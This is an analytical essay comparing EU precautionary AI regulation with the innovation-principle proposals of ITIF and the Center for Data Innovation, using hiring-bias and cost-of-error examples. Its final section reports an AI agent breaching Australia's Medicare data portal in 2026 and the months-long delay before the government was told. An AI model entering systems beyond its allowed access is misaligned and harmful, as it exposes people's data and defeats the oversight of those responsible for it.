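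Rules about conduct are attractive because they apply whatever technology is used. A manager who discriminates without software does the same wrong as one who discriminates with it, and a law against discrimination does not go out of date when the software changes. The AI Act partly follows this approach, since its list of high-risk uses consists largely of activities, but its extra duties apply only when those activities involve AI.

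The best reason for those extra duties is scale. New and Castro pointed out that one loan officer decides a handful of applications a week, while a flawed algorithm can misjudge hundreds across a bank. They accepted that this greater risk warrants closer scrutiny. They wanted existing sector regulators to provide it, with more technical staff, and opposed creating a single authority for all algorithms.

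### One hiring tool under two regimes

Suppose a software company builds a program that ranks job applicants and trains it on ten years of hiring records. The program learns to mark down people from certain postcodes where most residents belong to an ethnic minority, so it unintentionally disadvantages that minority. Thirty employers want to buy it.

Under the AI Act's high-risk rules, the software company must examine its training data, test the program, document the results and complete a conformity assessment before selling it. For hiring tools, the Act lets the company carry out this assessment itself, so no official approves the product. The company pays for this work and recovers what it can through the price. It has to show only that the program meets the Act's requirements. If the company compares rankings across ethnic groups, it will probably find the problem and retrain the program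 before anyone misses out on a job. If its testing is poor, the biased program will still go on sale, and authorities can later demand the documentation.

Under the Center's proposals, the company can sell the program as soon as it is ready. The thirty employers are the operators, and anti-discrimination law applies to each of them whether or not they use the software. Each employer decides whether to test the program and pays for its own tests. If none of them tests it, the bias harms rejected applicants until someone discovers it. A regulator must then show that an employer broke the law and caused significant harm, and the employer must show what controls it had. The penalty could range from nothing, for an employer that checked its results regularly and dropped the program when it saw the pattern, to a large sum for one that never checked. The developer would owe no penalty under the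 framework, though it might lose its customers.

A fair program reaches employers sooner under the Center's regime. The regime may not be cheaper overall, because thirty employers might each test the same product. New and Castro expected the market to fix this, because operators worried about penalties would demand well-tested software, and developers who could not supply it would lose sales.

Whether the threat of a penalty leads an employer to test a hiring program for bias depends on the chance of getting caught. If a test costs €20,000 and the penalty for neglect is €500,000, an employer that cares only about money will test when it thinks the chance of a penalty is above 4%. With a biased hiring program, the chance could easily be lower.

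### Bias that nobody notices

A rejected applicant usually sees neither their own score nor anyone else's, so they cannot tell whether the program treated them unfairly. New and Castro conceded this in a very similar case, an online jobs board whose advertising algorithm uses postcodes that happen to be a proxy for race. They wrote that the harm might not be obvious to the public, regulators or even the operator, and that businesses would have little profit motive to look for it. Elsewhere in the report they predicted that no company would buy screening software once another had found it to be racist and said so, which is plausible but depends on someone finding the bias first.

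Chivot and Castro observed in their 2019 feedback that Europeans already often don't know why they didn't get a job. This is a fair argument against singling out AI, but it also shows a weakness in the existing law their proposal relies on. Under EU equality law, an applicant who presents facts that suggest discrimination can shift the burden of proof to the employer, but someone who has only a rejection email has no such facts. Chivot and Castro also wanted to remove the GDPR's broad right to human review of automated decisions and to limit explanations to basic information. Instead, they would have made rights such as appeal depend on how serious a decision was, whether a person or an algorithm made it. The AI Act will require employers to tell applicants when a high-risk system helps to decide about them, which at least gives applicants a reason to ask about the decision.

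Hidden bias also undermines the condition that Castro and Chivot set for new rules, "clear evidence of consumer harm". If nobody has to look for bias, the evidence may never appear, even if the harm is common.

Jenny Yang, a former chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, drew the opposite conclusion in testimony to Congress. She argued that people should study technology that classifies workers before using it, as they would a driverless car or a diagnostic algorithm.

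Audits and stronger enforcement are ways to find bias without requiring approval before sale. In *Event Recap*, Chivot (2020) reported that panellists at a Center event on AI in hiring favoured transparency, industry best practice and enforcement. The Center for Data Innovation (2023) later argued that auditors should concentrate on the parts of a model most likely to cause harm, instead of trying to make every decision explainable. In the invented case, a regulator could send the employers pairs of applications identical except for the postcode and compare the rankings, without waiting for a complaint.

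The quality of such audits is uncertain. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* welcomes them as a flexible tool but calls the algorithmic audit "ill-defined and inexact". This lack of definition affects checks before sale just as much, since a company cannot test well for bias until someone has defined a good test. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, objects that audits put the main burden on those with the fewest resources and may entrench the industry's power.

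Voluntary audits would do little about employers who prefer not to know. To answer the objection, regulators would have to run audits themselves or make them compulsory, and a compulsory audit before first use would be much the same as the conformity assessment Chivot opposed. An audit after launch can use real applicants' results, which no developer has before release, but some of those applicants will have missed out on jobs before the audit.

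## The case for precaution

Defenders of precaution want someone to check a product for serious mistakes before it goes on sale, so that the mistakes aren't found only after they have harmed people like those job applicants. Kaivanto's *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (2025) and Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues' *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) respond by name to Castro and McLaughlin's ITIF report. The other defenders address the general position that Chivot shared, usually while commenting on the White Paper or the AI Act.

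### How precautionary EU policy is

Chivot accused the Commission of embracing the precautionary principle. One answer is that her arguments work against strong precaution, while the EU practises a weak form that adjusts its demands to the risk. The White Paper partly supports this, since its checks would not have applied to most AI and would have shifted only part of the burden of proof to the producer.

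In one respect the White Paper was laxer than weak precaution. Its test for high-risk AI depended on whether significant risks were likely to arise, whereas Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration starts with how serious the threat is. Researchers then at the University of Oxford objected in the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Consultation on the European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that the worst accidents are usually unlikely. AI in a nuclear power plant might escape the rules because nobody expects it to fail, even though one failure could do enormous damage.

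In *EU Commission publishes white paper on AI regulation 20 days before schedule*, an article for the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril complained that the Commission treated the benefits of AI as real and the risks as merely "potential". He noted that a draft had discussed banning real-time facial recognition, but that in the final version the Commission saw no need even for a moratorium. Chivot found the same white paper contradictory. The Commission wanted to promote AI and address its risks, and Chivot thought its measures to address the risks would defeat the aim of promoting AI.

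The AI Act requires less than some defenders of precaution hoped. In *Response to the European Commission's consultation on AI*, Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2020) urged the Commission to keep assessment by independent testing centres. The Act instead lets companies assess some high-risk systems themselves, including hiring tools. In *The European Normative Response to the Data Society*, Gulotta (2026) argues that the Act relies too heavily on self-assessment, and objects that only a small fraction of high-risk systems need an assessment of their effect on fundamental rights.

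Other evidence supports Chivot. In *The EU's AI Power Play*, Csernatoni (2025) attributes to the EU a "strong precautionary and ethics-driven philosophy", though she is no ally of Chivot's and worries that the EU is now deregulating too much. In July 2025 the Commission itself invoked the principle in guidelines on the AI Act's bans. It argued that judgements of whether manipulative AI causes significant harm should count indirect and systemic effects as well as immediate ones. According to Gulotta, this was the first time the Commission had referred to the principle in relation to AI. If she is right, the 2020 White Paper did not refer to it, and Chivot was describing the paper's spirit rather than its wording.

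On balance, the EU's approach is closer to weak precaution than to strong, because it shifts part of the burden of proof for a limited set of uses and leaves most AI alone. Chivot's side can answer that a startup waiting for an assessor loses the same money whatever the principle is called. That's true, but whether a particular check is worth that cost depends on the product. It may be for a credit-scoring tool but not for a dating app.

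### Safeguards and trust

Chivot thought that special rules would make buyers suspicious of AI. The Centre for the Governance of AI predicted in the 2020 consultation that trustworthy technology would make European AI more competitive, because accidents and misuse could destroy the trust the industry needs. Its example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which public reaction helped slow the growth of nuclear power in the United States. The centre also cited surveys in which most Europeans wanted AI to be managed carefully. It supported independent checks on high-risk systems before they are sold, but warned that disproportionate or inflexible rules could stifle innovation.

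There is a good economic reason to take this argument seriously, though the centre did not spell it out. When one company's product causes a scandal, buyers may turn away from its competitors too. Each company therefore bears only part of the damage its carelessness causes, so it has too little reason to be careful. A rule that binds every company can correct this. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, has since made a similar case to American policymakers, warning that a single large AI disaster could undermine public trust and stall innovation.

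Belfield and colleagues, whose submission the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge published, used the trust argument more narrowly. They wrote that a voluntary label for lower-risk AI could "promote trust and uptake". Their case for compulsory outside checks was different:

- Self-assessment had already failed at companies such as Volkswagen and Boeing.
- Developers are often not experts in the harm their systems could cause.
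- Small firms would struggle to build their own system of assessment, so shared testing centres would help them compete.

They also saw no sense in having strict rules for building a power plant and lighter ones for the AI that operates it. Their point about small firms answers the worry that assessments burden those firms most, if the testing centres charge them little.

Some supporters of safeguards disliked the appeal to trust. SHERPA (2020), a research consortium, told the Commission that engineers and ethicists mean very different things by "trust", which makes it an "inadequate basis for effective governance". SHERPA wanted protection from harm to come first. The warning is sensible because a reassuring label can raise sales even if the check behind it doesn't work.

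Chivot told Fortune in 2019 that pessimism about AI "will only breed more opposition" to using it, a remark that ITIF reproduced. The nuclear example offers her side a better reply. Three Mile Island had a federal licence to operate, so official approval in advance prevented neither the accident nor the loss of confidence. Neither Chivot nor the centre offered evidence of how rules change demand for AI. The effect may well vary, since a hospital wants proof that a diagnostic tool works before buying it, while people choosing a dating app probably don't check whether it is certified.

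Checks also build deserved trust only if they work. The Centre for the Governance of AI conceded that testing methods were far from good enough for safety-critical AI and asked the Commission to fund research on them. Five years later, the European Commission (2025) admitted in its proposal to simplify the AI Act that missing standards and delays in appointing assessment bodies could raise companies' costs and slow innovation. Chivot's side can fairly ask what an assessor certifies when nobody knows how to test the product. A defender of precaution would answer that a product nobody can test should not be used in a power plant.

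### The costs of two kinds of error

Kaivanto, an economist at Lancaster University, argues that regulators do not have to choose between precaution and innovation. A regulator can err by blocking a safe product, which deprives society of its benefits, or by allowing a harmful one, which causes damage. The weak forms of the precautionary and innovation principles both require regulators to take full account of the losses from both mistakes, so regulators can follow both principles at once. On this view, the White Paper's two aims were compatible.

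Kaivanto's model comes from signal detection theory, a branch of statistics about telling a real signal from noise. The regulator sees uncertain evidence about a product and restricts the product if the signs of harm pass a threshold. The best threshold depends on this ratio:

(chance that the product is safe × cost of blocking a safe product) ÷ (chance that it is harmful × cost of allowing a harmful product)

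If the ratio is very small, the regulator should apply weak precaution and restrict the product without waiting for better evidence. If it is very large, the regulator should allow the product despite the uncertainty. If it is in between, the regulator should wait and monitor. This middle range shrinks as the evidence gets less informative, and disappears when the evidence is worthless.

An invented case shows how much depends on the size of the loss. Suppose a new AI product brings society a benefit of 100 if it is safe and a loss of 1,000 if it is harmful, and no useful evidence exists on which it is. If *p* is the chance of harm, release pays on average only when

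100 × (1 − *p*) > 1,000 × *p*

This means *p* must be below 100/1,100, or about 9%, so a regulator who thinks the product is 85% likely to be safe should still refuse to approve it.

If the company can withdraw the product early when it proves harmful, the loss is capped at 50 and the threshold rises to 100/150, or about 67%. The regulator should then allow even some products that will probably do harm, because the possible benefit is larger than the possible loss.

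Castro and McLaughlin advise governments to wait for problems and then design targeted solutions. The invented case suggests this is good advice when someone will notice the harm quickly and can undo it. People don't notice hidden bias in hiring quickly. Harm can also be hard to undo. Eguiluz and colleagues cite a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980: while a technology is new and easy to change, nobody can foresee its harms, and once the harms are plain, changing it is slow and expensive. IRGC's *Nine recommendations for the governance of AI systems* suggests considering precaution for some uses of AI for a similar reason, since digital technology can spread faster than researchers can gather good evidence about it.

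A check before sale changes the sums again. Suppose that a test costs 10, catches four out of five harmful products and never fails a safe one. With no early withdrawal, and the loss back at 1,000, the average results are:

| Chance of harm | Release without testing | Test first, release if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89 | 87 |
| 5% | 45 | 75 |
| 20% | −120 | 30 |

Testing is worthwhile once the chance of harm exceeds 1.25%. Below that, it loses more than it saves, which is Chivot's point about dating apps. At 20%, the regulator should block an untested product, but testing makes release worthwhile, so precaution here leads to more innovation. These results depend on the quality of the test. If it catches only one harmful product in twenty, testing first at a 5% chance of harm yields 37.5, less than releasing the product untested.

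Kaivanto thinks regulatory sandboxes make sense because they limit the scale and length of a trial, which keeps the possible loss small while the regulator learns. They suit specific applications better than general-purpose models, whose uses are too open-ended for anyone to list all the losses a mistake could cause. Kaivanto also concedes that interest groups would fight over every number in the calculation. If people distrust the science altogether, a small disagreement about losses can lead one group to demand an end to all restrictions and another to demand an end to AI development.

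Delay can also cause irreversible harm. Castro and McLaughlin point to research suggesting that genetically modified crops could have saved thousands of lives in African countries that were slow to approve them. If that research is right, those deaths resulted from blocking a safe product, and an honest assessment of precaution has to include them.

### Whether AI resembles nuclear power

Kaivanto calls ITIF's innovation principle a mirror image of the most extreme form of precaution, saying it refuses to weigh innovation against anything else. This is unfair to Castro and McLaughlin, who accept targeted rules and even accept the precautionary principle for nuclear power, because a mistake there can be catastrophic. Both sides therefore agree that some technologies call for precaution, and part of their dispute is whether AI is one of them.

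In 2019 Castro and McLaughlin dismissed Elon Musk's warnings about AI as "nonsense" and quoted the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who said that a robot takeover "has no chance of coming to pass". Eguiluz and colleagues cite a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement is a judgement and does not prove that the danger exists, but it makes the possibility harder to dismiss.

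AI also varies too much for precaution to be right or wrong in every case. The Centre for the Governance of AI gave the example of the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and briefly wiped about a trillion dollars off the US stock market. The market soon recovered, partly because of circuit breakers, automatic trading halts that the US regulator had required after the crash of 1987. The example supports both sides, because the regulator had learned from an earlier disaster, as ITIF recommends, but the rule was already in place when the algorithms failed. The centre warned that similar failures in defence or cybersecurity might be irreversible, in which case there might be no second chance to apply the lesson. By ITIF's own reasoning about nuclear power, AI that could fail catastrophically deserves precaution, even if most AI does not.

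### Rights and documented harms

Some defenders reject this kind of arithmetic, because they think that certain harms should not be traded against benefits at all. Eguiluz and colleagues ask whether AI that systematically violates fundamental rights counts as innovation in the first place. They answer Castro and McLaughlin directly, arguing that the harms are documented and no longer speculative. Their examples include a deepfake recording of a candidate in Slovakia's 2023 election, AI-generated sexual images in a Spanish case involving minors, and SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that a court found in 2020 to violate human rights. (They also link that ruling to the Dutch government's resignation, which in fact followed a separate scandal over childcare benefits.)

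These cases show that AI has already caused harm, but they are weaker evidence that new rules are needed. The court stopped SyRI under existing human rights law four years before the AI Act, which is the outcome Chivot would have hoped for. SyRI was also a government system, and her colleagues New and Castro had already accepted impact assessments for important decisions by public agencies. Eguiluz and colleagues weaken their broader case by defining innovation as responsible innovation. Under that definition, regulation that stops irresponsible AI cannot reduce innovation, even if it leads to fewer new products.

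Gulotta goes further, arguing that if a technology could seriously undermine fundamental rights, precaution may mean not using it until science shows that it is safe. This is strong precaution, so the position Chivot argues against does have defenders, at least among scholars. Gulotta accepts that it may slow innovation. She thinks the principle could, for example, justify stopping deepfake tools on platforms that minors use, because nobody yet knows how deeply such tools affect children. She does not regard later court rulings as an effective substitute for precaution. But she notes that under EU case law a purely hypothetical risk is not enough to justify action, and that the amount of uncertainty needed may depend on which right is at stake.

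Refusing to trade rights against benefits is difficult because people also violate rights without using AI. If an employer's managers discriminate more often than a hiring program would, keeping the program off the market until someone proves it harmless leaves more applicants facing discrimination. However important a right is, a law can protect it either by requiring a check before sale or by punishing violations afterwards. The argument from rights is strongest when no later remedy can restore what the victim has lost, as when classmates circulate a fake sexual image of a child.

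### An AI agent in a Medicare portal

Castro and McLaughlin wrote that "speculative concerns should not hold back concrete benefits". *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) describes an incident that tests this claim. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

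The breach means that the worry about an AI agent breaking into a government system is no longer speculative. It is less clear whether the breach supports checks before sale. Its direct effects were minor, as ITIF would expect of most AI failures, and an assessment of a single use, such as hiring, would not have covered this risk. But a government that waits for harm before acting must first discover the harm, which took about three months in this case.

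Chivot was writing about the AI of 2019 and 2020, and her examples were mostly systems built for one job, such as scoring loans. She can't fairly be faulted for not foreseeing agents like this one, particularly since the White Paper had no rules for general-purpose models either. But two submissions to the same consultation saw part of the problem. The Centre for the Governance of AI warned that systems with general abilities, such as personal assistants, might be missed by a test based on single sectors while posing more risk than AI confined to one sector. Belfield and colleagues wanted companies that supply multi-purpose AI components to meet the high-risk requirements too.
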